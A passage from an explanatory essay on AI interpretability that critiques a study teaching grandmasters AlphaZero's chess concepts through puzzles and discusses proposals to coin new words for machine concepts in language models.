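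The study also had no control group, so it's unclear what caused the improvement. The puzzles in the last phase may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random. A grandmaster who had just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may also have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a stranger one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already routinely search for unusual ideas.

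That reply is only partly convincing, since the first grandmaster solved none of the 12 puzzles before the training and five after it. A better test would be to teach a grandmaster one set of concepts, then compare the change in scores on new puzzles for those concepts with the change on puzzles for concepts the grandmaster hadn't studied. If both scores rose equally, the grandmaster would have learned something about AlphaZero's style in general. Four players are too few to settle the question, and Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

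### A concept known only by its examples

Schut and colleagues describe two puzzles for the same concept. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king. White could later give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, valued at six together. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

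In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster called the move useful but the follow-up "not natural". On the puzzles for this concept, the same player scored zero out of four before training and two out of four afterward.

Provoking a weakness and giving up material for a long-term advantage are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero's way of combining them is new. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, and they wrote the descriptions of the concept themselves. They also linked its direction to the directions for known concepts and found a connection with "space", but this doesn't explain what is new about the concept.

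The puzzles may not share a single idea, because the direction could be polysemantic and fit several kinds of plan. Even if they do share one, a grandmaster who solves new puzzles may have learned a slightly different idea that leads to the same moves. Defining a CAV with photographs leaves the same uncertainty about what the direction represents.

### Coining new words

Schut and colleagues write that any description of a new concept will resemble existing concepts, because words already have ideas attached to them, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) generalize this proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Been Kim also worked on TCAV and both AlphaZero studies.

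They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and so treat understanding a machine as a communication problem. They propose coining words for human concepts that we want to teach machines and for machine concepts that we need to learn. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. For AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, "good move" would be too general and a list of the exact moves too specific.

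As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues created two new words for language models, programs that generate text. One controls the length of a model's answers, and the other makes the answers more varied. People already understood both concepts and had words for them. The experiments therefore show that a new word can help people tell a machine what they want, but not that it can help them understand a machine concept they lacked before, as words for AlphaZero's unnamed directions would need to do.

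One objection to coining new words is that existing words are often enough, as they were for the high-low frequency detectors. That term is a convenient abbreviation, but the researchers could coin it only after they had worked out what the units did. Without that understanding, a reader would learn no more from a new word for one of AlphaZero's directions than from "unit 314".

On the other hand, people learn words from examples before they can define them. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, and a word would have let them discuss the idea, point it out in other games and notice when they disagreed about it. If several of them studied the same puzzles separately and then chose the same unfamiliar positions as examples of the new word, that would be good evidence that they shared its meaning. Each grandmaster in the study received different concepts, so the results can't show whether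 they would agree.
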